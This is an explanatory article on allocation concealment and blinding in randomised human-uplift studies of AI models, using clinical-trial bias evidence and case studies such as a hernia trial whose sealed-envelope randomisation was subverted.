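# Allocation concealment and blinding in human-uplift studies of AI models

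## What allocation concealment and blinding protect in an uplift study

A human-uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task. The investigators assign some participants to an AI condition, where they may use the model, and others to a control condition, where they use something else, often a search engine. They then compare the two groups' performance. (Clinical researchers call the conditions "arms".) Such studies have covered software development, legal work, education, cybersecurity and biology, and several test whether a chatbot could help someone do serious harm. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run such studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials, with a median of 110 participants. AI developers and governments increasingly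 use the results to decide how to release or regulate a model, so an error in the comparison can affect those decisions.

Clinical researchers protect such comparisons with allocation concealment and blinding. Allocation concealment keeps upcoming assignments unknown to participants and recruiters until enrolment is final. Blinding then hides the assignment from as many of the people it might influence as possible: participants, staff, graders and analysts. Uplift researchers can nearly always conceal allocation. They usually cannot blind participants, who can see whether they have a chatbot, so they have to partly compensate by other means.

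### One trial from recruitment to analysis

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and worked alone on five practical laboratory tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The 77 participants in the AI condition could use the internet and the then-current large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The 76 in the control condition could use only the internet. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, and the investigators preregistered completion of all three as their main outcome. Four people in the AI condition (5.2%) and five in the control condition (6.6%) completed all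 three.

Chance could easily explain that difference. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a large handicap. Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) argues from the chat transcripts that newer models could show more uplift.

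The investigators first recruited participants by advertising around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events, and they excluded anyone who refused randomisation. Nobody has been assigned to a condition at this stage of a study, so only knowledge of upcoming assignments can bias it. A recruiter who finds out that the next place is in the AI group may, without fully intending to, save it for an applicant who seems likely to do well with a chatbot. A volunteer who learns before consenting that the next place is in the control group may reconsider giving up eight weeks.

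All 153 then took a four-hour course in using LLMs. Because the course came before assignment, nobody could put in less effort on learning that they would not get an LLM. For the same reason, the baseline test of skill that many studies give should also come before assignment. In *Beyond Access* (2026), a study of undergraduates learning statistics with and without an LLM, 57 students began, but the investigators assigned only the 50 who completed the first week's run-in, so the other seven cannot have skewed the comparison. In the Active Site trial, participants took the baseline surveys in the fifth session, after four sessions under their assigned condition. Those sessions would not have changed anyone's level of education, but they could have changed how participants judged themselves.

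An independent statistician randomly assigned all 153 people at once (batch randomisation), and knowledge of the assignments then spread. Participants almost certainly learned their condition when they sat down at a study laptop that either offered the chatbots or blocked them. Participants who know their condition may work harder, give up sooner, look for help elsewhere, or stop coming. A supervisor who knows it may encourage one group more than the other.

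In the final stage, grading and analysis, Hong and colleagues did not tell graders or analysts which condition each participant was in. An analyst who knows the groups can bias a result by choosing a favourable outcome or dropping inconvenient participants. Intention-to-treat analysis guards against the second problem because it compares people by the condition they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. In the Active Site trial, 25 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis kept them in their original groups as non-completers.

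The table sets out the same course for a study with its baseline test in the usual place, before the assignment.

| Stage | Who could know the condition | What that knowledge could distort |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Recruiters, if they can read or guess the next assignment | Whom they approach, accept or put off |
| Consent | Volunteers, if a recruiter lets it slip or the schedule gives it away | Who agrees to take part |
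| Baseline test | The same people, through the same leaks | Effort on the test, and who comes back after it |
| Assignment | Whoever holds the list, then the participant | Whether the assignment stands or someone quietly redraws it |
| Work with the tool | Participants, nearly always, and the staff who support them | Effort, persistence, outside help, dropping out |
| Grading | Graders, if someone tells them or the work itself shows it | Scores, above all where they rest on judgement |
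| Analysis | Analysts, if the data file names the groups | Choice of outcomes, time points and exclusions |

### The random sequence, concealment and blinding

The steps before assignment depend on the allocation sequence, the random list that assigns a condition to each successive participant or task. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the commentary on the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, requires that each participant have a known probability of receiving each condition before assignment, and that a chance process nobody can predict then determine which one they receive. A coin toss would meet this definition, though the commentary advises against using one. Many trials use permuted blocks, which are short runs that contain each condition a fixed number of times in random order. Blocks keep the groups close in size but make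 the sequence somewhat easier to guess.

Alternation does not satisfy the definition. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had ten people without a science background answer biology questions, and switched each person between the AI and control conditions from one task to the next. They accurately call this assignment deterministic, since anyone who remembers the condition of the last task knows the condition of the next. Hopewell and colleagues say that methods like this should not even be called "quasi-random".

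*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), the companion commentary for trial protocols, names two decisions that allocation concealment protects, the participant's decision to consent and the recruiter's decision to enrol. Both have to be final before anyone learns the assignment. A random sequence prevents people from working out the next assignment from the previous ones, and concealment prevents them from reading it in advance. A study needs both because people can predict alternating assignments even if they are in opaque, sealed envelopes, and can read a random list if it is pinned to the recruiter's wall.

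Hopewell and colleagues warn readers not to confuse allocation concealment, which protects the allocation sequence until assignment and is always possible, with blinding, which protects it after assignment and is sometimes impossible. Before assignment, investigators only have to hide an entry on a list, and a locked file or remote server can do that whether the treatment is a tablet, an operation or a chatbot. After assignment, participants receive the treatment itself, and hiding it depends on what it looks and feels like. Concealment can still fail in practice, for example if a careless team leaves the list in a shared folder.

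Blinding applies to particular people, so readers learn little from a single label for the whole study. Hopewell and colleagues cite a survey of 200 trials reported as "double blind". When asked, the trialists described 18 different combinations of blinded groups, and about one trial in five had not blinded participants, care providers or data collectors. Hopewell and colleagues recommend stating which groups were blinded. Hong and colleagues follow that advice when they call their trial "investigator-blinded" and state that they could not blind participants.

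Allocation concealment is also harder to maintain without blinding. When nobody is blinded, a recruiter who knows the length of a permuted block can see its past assignments and sometimes deduce the rest. Hopewell and colleagues note that people are much more likely to discover block sizes in unblinded trials. Most uplift studies are unblinded at least for participants, so an unpredictable sequence matters more in those that enrol people one at a time than in a placebo-controlled drug trial.

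### Selection, performance and detection bias

Selection bias is a difference between the groups that arises when someone's choice of whom or what to enter depends on the assignment. *Concealment and Masking*, a chapter by Yu, Cook and Heagerty in a textbook on clinical trials, gives the example of a clinician who believes that a new treatment is bad for older patients. If the clinician can predict the next assignment, they hold older patients back until it is to the control group, and the treatment group ends up younger.

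Without allocation concealment, a recruiter with an opinion about who works well with chatbots can bias an uplift study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that able applicants pass the study's task 60% of the time and the rest 20%, and that the AI model makes no difference to anyone. If assignment is fair, half of each group is able, and both groups pass at 40%. If the recruiter steers a few people so that 60% of the AI group and 40% of the control group are able, the AI group passes at 44% and the control group at 36%. The model then appears to raise the pass rate by eight percentage points. Small studies with rare successes are even easier to distort. In the Active Site trial, exchanging one control participant who finished for one AI participant who did not would have reversed the order of the two success rates. Nothing suggests that anyone did so, and the single batch gave recruiters no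 opportunity, but with only nine finishers among 153 people, even slight steering could easily have changed the result.

Performance bias arises when participants or staff behave differently because they know the condition. Suppose two novices get stuck on the same problem in the third week. The one with the chatbot rephrases the question and tries again. The one without it, who has known since the first day that the other group got the interesting tool, decides that the task is hopeless and stops trying hard. Part of the gap between them comes from having something to ask and part from disappointment, and the success rates alone do not show how much comes from each. When the change comes from what a participant believes the tool will do, it is called an expectancy effect. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those without, but they concede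 that an expectancy effect may have biased their estimates.

Knowledge of the condition can also affect who stays in a study. Hróbjartsson and colleagues list attrition bias, which arises from decisions to withdraw or to exclude someone from the analysis, among the biases that blinding is meant to prevent. In *Beyond Access*, 13 of the 50 assigned students missed too many topics to be included in the final analysis: four of 17 without an LLM, five of 17 with unrestricted use and four of 16 with guided use. These similar numbers are reassuring, but different kinds of students could still have left each group. Another seven students dropped out before assignment, so knowledge of their condition could not have influenced them.

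Detection bias, which the CONSORT and SPIRIT commentaries call ascertainment bias, arises when graders score differently because they know or guess the condition. For example, if experts mark written plans on a ten-point scale, a grader who recognises a chatbot's smooth, bulleted prose may raise the score because the plan seems thorough or lower it because it seems glib. Either would shift the comparison. The risk depends on the measure. Hopewell and colleagues think blinding assessors is unlikely to matter for an outcome as objective as death. In uplift studies, a multiple-choice test with a fixed key is nearly as objective, but scores for essays or code quality depend heavily on the grader's judgement.

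Allocation concealment protects only against selection bias. Blinding participants and staff protects against performance bias, and blinding graders protects against detection bias. Hróbjartsson and colleagues point out that investigators can almost always blind an outside assessor, even when they can blind nobody else. A study that cannot blind its participants can therefore still address much of the risk of bias by blinding its graders.

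### Why a chat window is harder to hide than a pill

Hróbjartsson and colleagues describe how investigators in drug trials blind participants by producing two treatments that look the same, one with the component under test and one without it. The placebo tablet has the same colour, size and taste as the real one. This is possible because the person who swallows a tablet cannot see its active ingredient.

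An AI model helps participants through the text they read. Participants will usually notice if a control version gives no useful answers, but a version that does give them contains the treatment. Zhang and colleagues state that no placebo for LLM access exists. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed often found blinding infeasible because the exchange with the model is explicit, conversational and central to the work. Partial substitutes include a sham AI, which investigators present as AI assistance although it gives none, and an active control, which is useful in its own right, such as a search engine or an older model.

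Sometimes participants cannot tell from the interface which group they are in. Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) describes a trial in which 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15 received help with mathematics by text, without knowing whether a person or a chatbot was answering. An LLM drafted some of the replies, and human tutors checked them before sending. Pupils with the supervised AI went on to solve 66.2% of new kinds of problems, against 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. The blinding worked because both groups received written replies. However, the trial compared two sources of help. It did not measure how pupils with AI compare with pupils who have nobody to ask, which is closer to what most uplift studies are designed to measure.

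Control participants can also get the treatment more easily in an uplift study than in a drug trial. A patient in the placebo group can seldom get the experimental drug, as one of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues observed, but a control participant in an uplift study may have a chatbot at home. If participants assigned to work without AI use it anyway, this contamination tends to make the model look less helpful than it is. The lack of blinding makes contamination worse because control participants know they are working without AI, whereas a patient on a good placebo does not know that anything is missing and has no particular reason to look for it.

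Whether participants' knowledge of their assignment is a flaw depends on the question. Paskov and colleagues note that behaviour driven by expectations can be interpreted as a confound to remove or as an integral part of realistic AI use. A study of what will happen when the public gets a new chatbot should keep the effect of participants' enthusiasm, since real users will also know what they are using. Hopewell and colleagues reason similarly about pragmatic trials, which try to stay close to everyday care, where patients know their treatment. But measuring how much the model's answers contribute requires removing the effect of enthusiasm. An unblinded trial is therefore decent evidence on the first question and weaker evidence on the second, and reports that switch between the two without saying so overstate their findings.

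### People or tasks as the unit of assignment

So far the unit of assignment has been the person, as in the Active Site trial, where each participant kept one condition for eight weeks. Investigators can instead assign tasks, so that the same person works with AI on some and without it on others. Zhang and colleagues did both. Their 47 participants with a technical background each got one condition, typically for a single long task, while the ten without a technical background switched between conditions over two months. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability between the groups, which is an advantage with only ten participants. It also suits studies of scarce professionals, such as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), in which experienced programmers worked on live tasks from open-source projects.

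When a study randomises tasks, "enrolment" means the decision to enter a particular task, and the participant often makes that decision, as a recruiter would in a trial that randomises people. A programmer who knows that the next task will be without AI can pick an easy one and save the tedious one for later, which introduces selection bias even though nobody has tampered with the list of people. To conceal the assignment, investigators have to fix the task and its description before revealing the condition.

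In Zhang and colleagues' alternating design, the ten participants picked their tasks from a shared spreadsheet that showed the starting condition. A rule sent them to whichever question set had the fewest completed tasks, which left them little freedom. Their choices are unlikely to explain a fourfold gain in accuracy, though they might have explained a smaller one. Blinding is also harder when each person meets both conditions. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn that participants in such trials are more likely to recognize even matched placebos, because they can compare the two treatments. A participant who has already used a chatbot in the study will notice at once when it is missing.

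## How much bias weak concealment and blinding have caused in clinical trials

Uplift researchers who cannot use every safeguard need to know how much bias each one prevents. Medical researchers have been estimating this since the 1990s. On average, trials with weak allocation concealment have overstated the benefits of treatments by about 10%, on a scale explained below. Unblinded assessors seem to cause larger errors when scores depend on judgement, although one large comparison found no such effect. The largest exaggerations come from unblinded patients who rate their own symptoms, but nearly all of that evidence is about acupuncture.

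### How researchers measure the bias

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials that ask the same question, such as whether a certain drug prevents migraine. A meta-epidemiological study collects many meta-analyses to study the trials' methods. Within each meta-analysis, researchers compare the results of trials that had a given safeguard, such as blinding, with the results of trials that lacked it. They then average these differences across all the meta-analyses. Comparing only within a meta-analysis prevents them from comparing a blinded trial of a weak drug with an unblinded trial of a strong one. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 24 meta-epidemiological studies, after excluding any that did not compare trials within meta-analyses.

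Researchers usually express the result as a ratio of odds ratios (ROR). The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. A trial's odds ratio (OR) is the odds in the treatment group divided by the odds in the control group. Then:

ROR = OR in trials without the safeguard ÷ OR in trials with it

Suppose several trials test a drug against relapse, with these invented results. In the blinded trials, 40 of 100 patients on the drug relapse, compared with 50 of 100 in the control group. The odds of relapse are 40/60 and 50/50, so the odds ratio is 0.67. In the unblinded trials, 30 of 100 patients on the drug relapse, compared with 50 of 100 in the control group, so the odds ratio is 0.43. The ratio of odds ratios (ROR) is 0.43 ÷ 0.67, or 0.64. An ROR of 1 would mean no average difference between the unblinded and blinded trials. Because relapse is a bad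 outcome, a lower odds ratio means a larger benefit, so an ROR below 1 means the unblinded trials showed more benefit. Researchers would call an ROR of 0.64 a 36% exaggeration of the odds ratio.

For outcomes on a scale, such as pain scores, researchers compare effects measured in standard deviations. Page and colleagues multiply the difference between two such effects by 1.814 to get the logarithm of the ROR.

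A few studies compare blinded and unblinded conditions within a single trial. For example, a blinded and an unblinded assessor may grade the same outcome in the same patients, or investigators may randomly assign patients to a blinded or an unblinded version of the trial. These designs are more trustworthy than comparisons between trials because little differs except the blinding.

### Weak allocation concealment

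The landmark 1995 study by Schulz and colleagues found, according to Page and colleagues, that trials with inadequate concealment and trials without double blinding gave more favourable estimates of treatments. In the BRANDO study of 2012, Savović and colleagues combined those data with six other collections and removed the duplicates. They estimated an ROR of 0.89 for inadequate or unclear concealment (95% interval 0.81 to 0.99), after adjusting for how the trials generated their random sequences and whether they were double blind. Page and colleagues pooled BRANDO with six further studies and obtained 0.90 (0.84 to 0.97). *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) is the most recent synthesis. It covers 41 studies of several safeguards and gives 0.92 (0.88 to 0.97) for concealment.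 These estimates probably share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

The bias associated with weak concealment differs between types of outcome. In Page and colleagues' review, the ROR for weak concealment was 0.80 for subjective outcomes, which depend on someone's judgement, but 1.02 for deaths and 1.03 for other objective outcomes. This is odd because steering healthier patients into the treatment group should also reduce deaths in that group, even though counting deaths involves no judgement. One possible explanation is that trials with weak concealment tend to have other flaws, which cause some of the measured bias. BRANDO's estimate moved slightly further from 1 after adjustment for double blinding, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, but researchers cannot adjust for flaws that nobody reported.

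In physical therapy trials, as in uplift studies, participants usually know which treatment they are getting. Armijo-Olivo, Saltaji and colleagues (2015), in *What is the influence of randomisation sequence generation and allocation concealment*, examined 393 physical therapy trials from 43 meta-analyses. They counted concealment as appropriate if the trial assigned patients centrally or used opaque, sealed, numbered envelopes. Only 45 trials (11.5%) met that standard, and 282 (72%) did not clearly report their method. Among the 198 trials usable for the comparison, those without appropriate concealment showed effects 0.12 standard deviations larger, though the interval (−0.06 to 0.30) includes no difference. When they pooled this result with an earlier study of osteoarthritis trials, the difference was 0.14 (0.02 to 0.26). They found no sign that subjective outcomes were affected more than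 objective ones, and they point out that the type of outcome does not change how easily a recruiter can predict a patient's prognosis.

Recruiters can also guess assignments from permuted blocks when a trial is unblinded. Page and colleagues found only one small study of this problem. In it, unblinded trials that used blocks showed effects 0.18 standard deviations larger than unblinded trials that didn't, but the interval ran from 0.47 larger to 0.11 smaller, so it remains unclear whether blocks exaggerate effects in unblinded trials.

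### Unblinded assessors and unblinded patients

In three reviews, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had graded the same outcome. Page and colleagues give the results, all for subjective outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ROR was 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96), the same as in the invented relapse example. For outcomes on a scale, unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 0.23 standard deviations. For the time until an event, the equivalent ratio was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93).

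That third review also included a few trials that treated an infection of the retina and compared oral and intravenous forms of the same drug. The ratio in those trials was 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82), so the unblinded assessors, if anything, favoured the control treatment, which was the intravenous form. Perhaps they expected it to work better. If so, unblinded grading biases results towards whichever treatment the assessor expects to work better, which in most medical trials is the new one.

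*Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials* (Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2014) provides the best evidence on bias from not blinding patients. It covers 12 trials, with 3,869 patients, that contained both a blinded and an unblinded comparison. Two of the trials had four groups: blinded treatment, blinded control, unblinded treatment and unblinded control. The other ten tested acupuncture in three groups: real acupuncture, sham acupuncture that patients believed was a second real treatment, and no acupuncture. Comparing real with sham acupuncture gives a blinded estimate of the effect, and comparing real with no acupuncture gives an unblinded one.

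When patients reported their own symptoms, the unblinded comparisons exaggerated the effect by an average of 0.56 standard deviations (0.41 to 0.71), which is more than the whole effect of many treatments. The exaggeration was 0.63 in the acupuncture trials but only 0.17 in the other two trials, where the confidence interval included zero. In the three-group trials, the figure is the difference between sham acupuncture and no treatment, so it combines patients' wish to give the expected answer with any real relief from the sham. Wang and colleagues' estimate for unblinded patients, an ROR of 0.36, is exactly what 0.56 standard deviations converts to, so it almost certainly comes from the same trials and adds no independent support.

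The bias seems to shrink or vanish when someone other than the patient takes the measurement. In one acupuncture trial with 560 arthritis patients, blinded observers timed patients as they stood up and walked. Blinding the patients made almost no difference (0.02 standard deviations, with an interval of about 0.2 either way). But in the trials that lasted more than two weeks, 7% of unblinded control patients dropped out, compared with 4% of blinded ones. In the two trials with usable counts, unblinded control patients were also about 1.5 times as likely to seek additional treatment, though the interval for that ratio just includes 1.

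Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, also known as the MetaBLIND study. They used 142 meta-analyses with 1,153 trials and separated the blinding of patients, care providers and assessors, which earlier studies had often grouped together as "double blind". The ROR was 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) for unblinded patients who reported their own outcomes, 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) for unblinded patients whose outcomes a blinded observer recorded, and 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes. Unblinded care providers made no visible difference either.

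Moustgaard and colleagues also scored how much each assessor-rated outcome depended on judgement. Heart rate scored low, infection of a surgical wound scored in the middle, and a depression rating scale scored high. The ROR rose with the score, from 0.94 to 1.05 to 1.10. It should fall if judgement lets bias in, but the intervals are so wide that the rise may be chance. An unplanned analysis of the same collection of trials found that weak allocation concealment exaggerated odds ratios by about 10%, much as earlier studies had found.

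### Why the estimates conflict

MetaBLIND compared different trials with each other, and trials that blind people also tend to do other things well. Moustgaard and colleagues found that trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates* (2022) reports that small size and a single centre are also associated with larger effects. Moustgaard and colleagues could adjust for only one such feature at a time. But such confounding is a weak explanation for their result, because other flaws should make unblinded trials look more biased, creating a false effect of blinding more often than hiding a real one.

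Confounding could also work in the opposite direction. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed 47 studies of blinding, suggests that investigators may try harder to blind a trial when its question is especially open to bias. The unblinded trials would then be those that needed blinding least, and comparing them with blinded trials would show little difference.

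Poor reporting also makes it harder to compare blinded and unblinded trials. MetaBLIND classified a drug trial as blinded for everyone if its report said "double blind" and mentioned a placebo, unless the report stated otherwise. It classified a trial as unblinded if the report mentioned neither. It also contacted the investigators of 54 unclear trials, and 28 replied. Any misclassified trial makes the two groups more alike. Blinding can also fail during a trial, for example when side effects reveal who received the drug, but the trial still counts as blinded. Pitre and colleagues therefore think that blinding may matter more than the pooled figures suggest.

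The evidence on unblinded assessors is more consistent than the headline results suggest. Pitre and colleagues pooled three studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials, 83 trials in all, and found an ROR of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92). Wang and colleagues estimate 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) for subjective outcomes. A true average between 0.86 and 0.92 would lie within both of those intervals and within MetaBLIND's. This argument is rough because the reviews overlap and cover different outcomes, but a modest average bias from unblinded assessors fits all the evidence better than no bias or a very large one. Errors in particular trials could still be much larger.

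For patient blinding, imprecision cannot explain the gap, because an ROR of 0.36 lies far outside MetaBLIND's interval. Differences between the treatments probably explain much of it. Two thirds of the MetaBLIND meta-analyses with patient-reported outcomes tested drugs, while acupuncture involves repeated, close contact with a practitioner who believes in it, which may raise patients' expectations. Other comparisons between trials have also found an effect of blinding. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* (Saltaji, Armijo-Olivo and colleagues, 2018) compared 224 trials in oral health and found effects 0.19 standard deviations larger (0.06 to 0.32) when trials did not blind both patients and assessors.

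### What carries over to uplift studies

The table converts the main estimates into results for a hypothetical uplift study in which 40% of the control group pass a task and the AI model helps nobody. The last column gives the AI group's apparent pass rate if a missing safeguard caused the same bias as in clinical trials. Because passing is a good outcome, the calculation divides the odds of passing by the ROR.

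| Missing safeguard | Type of outcome | Comparison | ROR | Apparent pass rate with a useless model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | All | Between trials (Page and colleagues) | 0.90 | 43% |
| Allocation concealment | Subjective | Between trials (Page and colleagues) | 0.80 | 45% |
| Blinded assessors | Subjective | Within trials (Page and colleagues) | 0.64 | 51% |
| Blinded assessors | Subjective | Between trials (Moustgaard and colleagues) | 1.01 | 40% |
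| Blinded patients | Self-reported | Within trials (Wang and colleagues) | 0.36 | 65% |
| Blinded patients | Self-reported | Between trials (Moustgaard and colleagues) | 0.91 | 42% |

These figures are not forecasts of the bias in uplift studies. The 65% comes from people rating their own pain and similar symptoms, so in an uplift study it is relevant to questions such as "How much did the tool help you?" but not to a test that participants either pass or fail.

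Instrument readings, such as the yield of a laboratory procedure, leave a grader almost no room for bias. The medical evidence on objective outcomes supports putting little effort into blinding whoever reads the instrument. It is much less reassuring about unblinded participants, because their effort can affect a yield, whereas a patient's effort cannot prevent death. A discouraged novice in the control group can do a procedure carelessly, and the instrument will accurately record a poor yield. The timed walk in the acupuncture trial is a closer parallel because walking speed depends partly on effort. Patients' knowledge of their assignment made no difference there, but that was a single trial of a short task, and uplift studies can require weeks of persistence.

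The same reasoning applies to passing a test with a fixed answer key or an automatic check. Selection bias remains a danger. Weak concealment made no visible difference to objective outcomes in most of the medical evidence, but a recruiter for an uplift study can often tell from people's education or computer experience who is likely to do well. If concealment is weak, the recruiter could steer those people into one group, and the imbalance would affect the results even on an objective test.

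Human-graded text, such as an essay or a written plan, most closely resembles the subjective outcomes for which unblinded assessors caused the largest errors. Graders' expectations could push scores either way, as the retina trials suggest. Investigators' hopes also differ between studies, since a company probably hopes for a large effect when it tests whether its model raises productivity and for no effect when it tests whether the model helps people make weapons.

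The evidence on dropout probably applies to all of these outcomes, as does the evidence that unblinded control patients sought additional treatment, which corresponds to contamination in uplift studies. If the least able control participants drop out, omitting them from the analysis shrinks the measured effect of the model, and counting them as failures increases it.

Concealment should come first because it takes very little effort and protects every kind of outcome, even though the average bias it prevents is modest. If people grade the work, blinding the graders deserves most of the remaining effort. If participants rate themselves, researchers would do better to replace or supplement those ratings with a measured outcome. In a very small study, adding participants may help more than further refining the concealment or blinding. The Active Site trial's main result was so imprecise that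 a bias of 10% would have made no practical difference to its conclusion.

Uplift studies appear to have no comparable body of evidence. The studies in Page and colleagues' review used a median of 26 meta-analyses and 229 trials each, whereas Paskov and colleagues' interviews covered only 16 uplift studies, on very different tasks. Pitre and colleagues recommend testing blinding inside ongoing trials. An uplift team could do this now, with little extra work, by having blinded and unblinded graders mark the same answers.

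## Drawing, storing and releasing the assignments

To conceal assignments, a team needs someone to draw the allocation sequence, a place to keep it, and an event that releases each entry. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2010), in *Individual patient data meta-analysis of acupuncture for chronic pain*, wanted to combine only trials whose concealment was beyond doubt, so they required that researchers be unable to predict a patient's group before unambiguously registering the patient, or to change the group afterwards. In an uplift study, a participant should count as registered only after consenting, finishing the baseline test, and being entered in a record that nobody can delete.

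Hróbjartsson and colleagues recommend that the people who draw and hide the sequence take no part in enrolling or assigning participants. Whoever drew the list probably still has a copy and could consult it while deciding whether to accept an applicant. A review of 108 trial protocols from 2016 found that 73% did not specify who would enrol or assign participants, and a review of 292 protocols from the same year found that 56% did not.

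### Sealed envelopes

In the oldest common method, someone prints each assignment on a card, seals each card in an opaque envelope and numbers the envelopes in order. The recruiter enrols a participant and then opens the next envelope, so the recruiter usually has the whole list within reach.

*ROBERT* (Heaton, 2019), a blog post about making randomisation verifiable, retells stories of cheating from a 2002 article by Schulz and Grimes. Clinicians held envelopes up to a light bulb to read the cards inside. One researcher took a very thick envelope to the hospital's X-ray department, which had stronger lights. Another clinician searched the chief investigator's office at night for the master list.

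Vickers and colleagues accept envelopes only if the team takes precautions. Someone with no other role in the trial should keep the envelopes and open each one only after the participant is registered. Foil or cardboard inside stops people from reading the card by holding the envelope up to a light, and consecutive numbers make it harder to open several envelopes and choose among them. Some teams also put carbon paper inside, so that a name written on the sealed envelope is copied onto the card. An uplift team might use envelopes for a classroom study, but the teacher should not keep them, because the teacher knows which pupils are strongest.

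### A surgical trial that replaced its envelopes

*Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial* (Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues, 2017) is a rare case of investigators reporting that somebody subverted the randomisation in their own trial. The trial, which they helped to run in the mid-1990s, tested a new hernia operation and involved 654 patients, 28 clinicians and 23 centres in the UK and Ireland. The new operation probably required a longer general anaesthetic, so surgeons were likely to think it less suitable for older, frailer patients.

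The first 327 patients got their assignments from sealed envelopes. The trial office prepared a separate numbered set for each clinician, using blocks of 5, 10 or 15 in random order. After opening an envelope, the clinician sent the office a form with the envelope's number and the patient's details. For the next 327 patients, clinicians had to telephone the office first. Staff there typed the patient's details into a database, which then generated the assignment.

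The table gives the median age in each group, with the number of patients in brackets. Kennedy and colleagues looked separately at the five clinicians who recruited more than 25 patients in the envelope period.

| Recruited by | Envelopes, new operation | Envelopes, control | Telephone, new operation | Telephone, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | 62 (64) | 61 (66) | 57 (38) | 57 (37) |
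| Clinician 2 | 43 (19) | 52 (17) | 60 (13) | 51 (12) |
| Clinician 3 | 57 (24) | 72 (19) | 61 (2) | 70 (2) |
| Clinician 4 | 33 (13) | 69 (13) | 63 (14) | 65 (14) |
| Clinician 5 | 47 (14) | 72 (14) | 57 (12) | 62 (12) |
| All others | 64 (35) | 59 (29) | 59 (83) | 56 (88) |
| Everyone | 59 (169) | 63 (158) | 59 (162) | 57 (165) |

In the envelope period, patients assigned to the new operation were younger overall (p < 0.01), and three clinicians accounted for the difference. Clinician 4's two groups differed in age by 36 years (p < 0.001). The groups of clinicians 3 and 5 also differed in age (p < 0.01 and p < 0.03, respectively). The three clinicians had recruited 97 of the 327 patients, and the investigators left these clinicians' results out of the trial's final analysis.

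The returned forms showed that one surgeon never used envelopes 3, 11 and 16, and gave patients 15 to 20 the envelopes numbered 14, 18, 20, 24, 22 and 23. Kennedy and colleagues doubt that the changes of order mattered much, because the skipped card and the one used differed in only two of five cases. Surgeons could also have read a card through the envelope and then decided whether to enrol the patient, which would have left the numbers in order.

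After the switch to the telephone, the age differences were small enough to be due to chance. This was partly because the new system also used minimisation, which chose assignments to keep the groups similar on five characteristics, including age. Clinician 3 also recruited only four patients by telephone, which further weakens the comparison with the envelope period. The age differences within the envelope period are stronger evidence against envelopes, because a sound procedure would almost never produce them. About 11% of the trials that four major medical journals published in 2016 still used envelopes.

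### Central assignment and its uplift counterparts

With central assignment, the recruiter has to give the participant's name to an independent office or website before learning the condition. The recruiter can't look through several assignments and pick one, as they could by opening several envelopes, because the next assignment is already tied to that name. Central assignment can still fail. Kennedy and colleagues cite a trial in which somebody subverted a central telephone service, probably because its blocks were predictable.

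The timing of the release also matters. Hróbjartsson and colleagues quote the protocol of a surgical trial in which the anaesthetist reveals the assignment only once the patient is under general anaesthetic with all lines in place. By then the surgical team has made every decision that the assignment might have influenced. The closest equivalent in an uplift study is the start of the first working session. Releasing assignments then, instead of at sign-up, also avoids giving them to people who never turn up.

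Many trials keep the list in the software that stores their data, such as the widely used REDCap (Research Electronic Data Capture). A statistician uploads the allocation table, and staff see only a single entry when they randomise an enrolled participant. Vickers and colleagues accept any computerised system whose passwords or other security enforce their two conditions. Concealment therefore depends on who has administrator rights. It fails if a recruiter can open the table or create dummy participants to see the next assignment.

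In an uplift study, unlike a surgical trial, the same server can hold the assignment list and deliver the treatment, so no recruiter has to see the list. When a participant finishes the baseline test, the server locks the consent form and the answers, takes the next unused assignment, logs it with the time, and switches on either the AI tool or the control tool. If the study assigns tasks rather than participants, the server locks the task description before taking the assignment.

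Such a server needs protection from participants as well as staff. Someone assigned to the control condition can sign up again with another email address to try to get the chatbot, so the server should check identities before it assigns anyone. Engineers can usually read the assignment table or switch a tool on by hand. The team should give that access to someone who does not recruit or grade, and should record manual changes in a log that nobody can edit.

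### Assigning everyone at once or one at a time

Batch randomisation makes concealment much easier. Once everyone has consented and taken the baseline test, and the team has closed the list, foreknowledge of the assignments cannot affect who enters the study. Participants may still leave when they learn their condition, which is one reason to use an intention-to-treat analysis.

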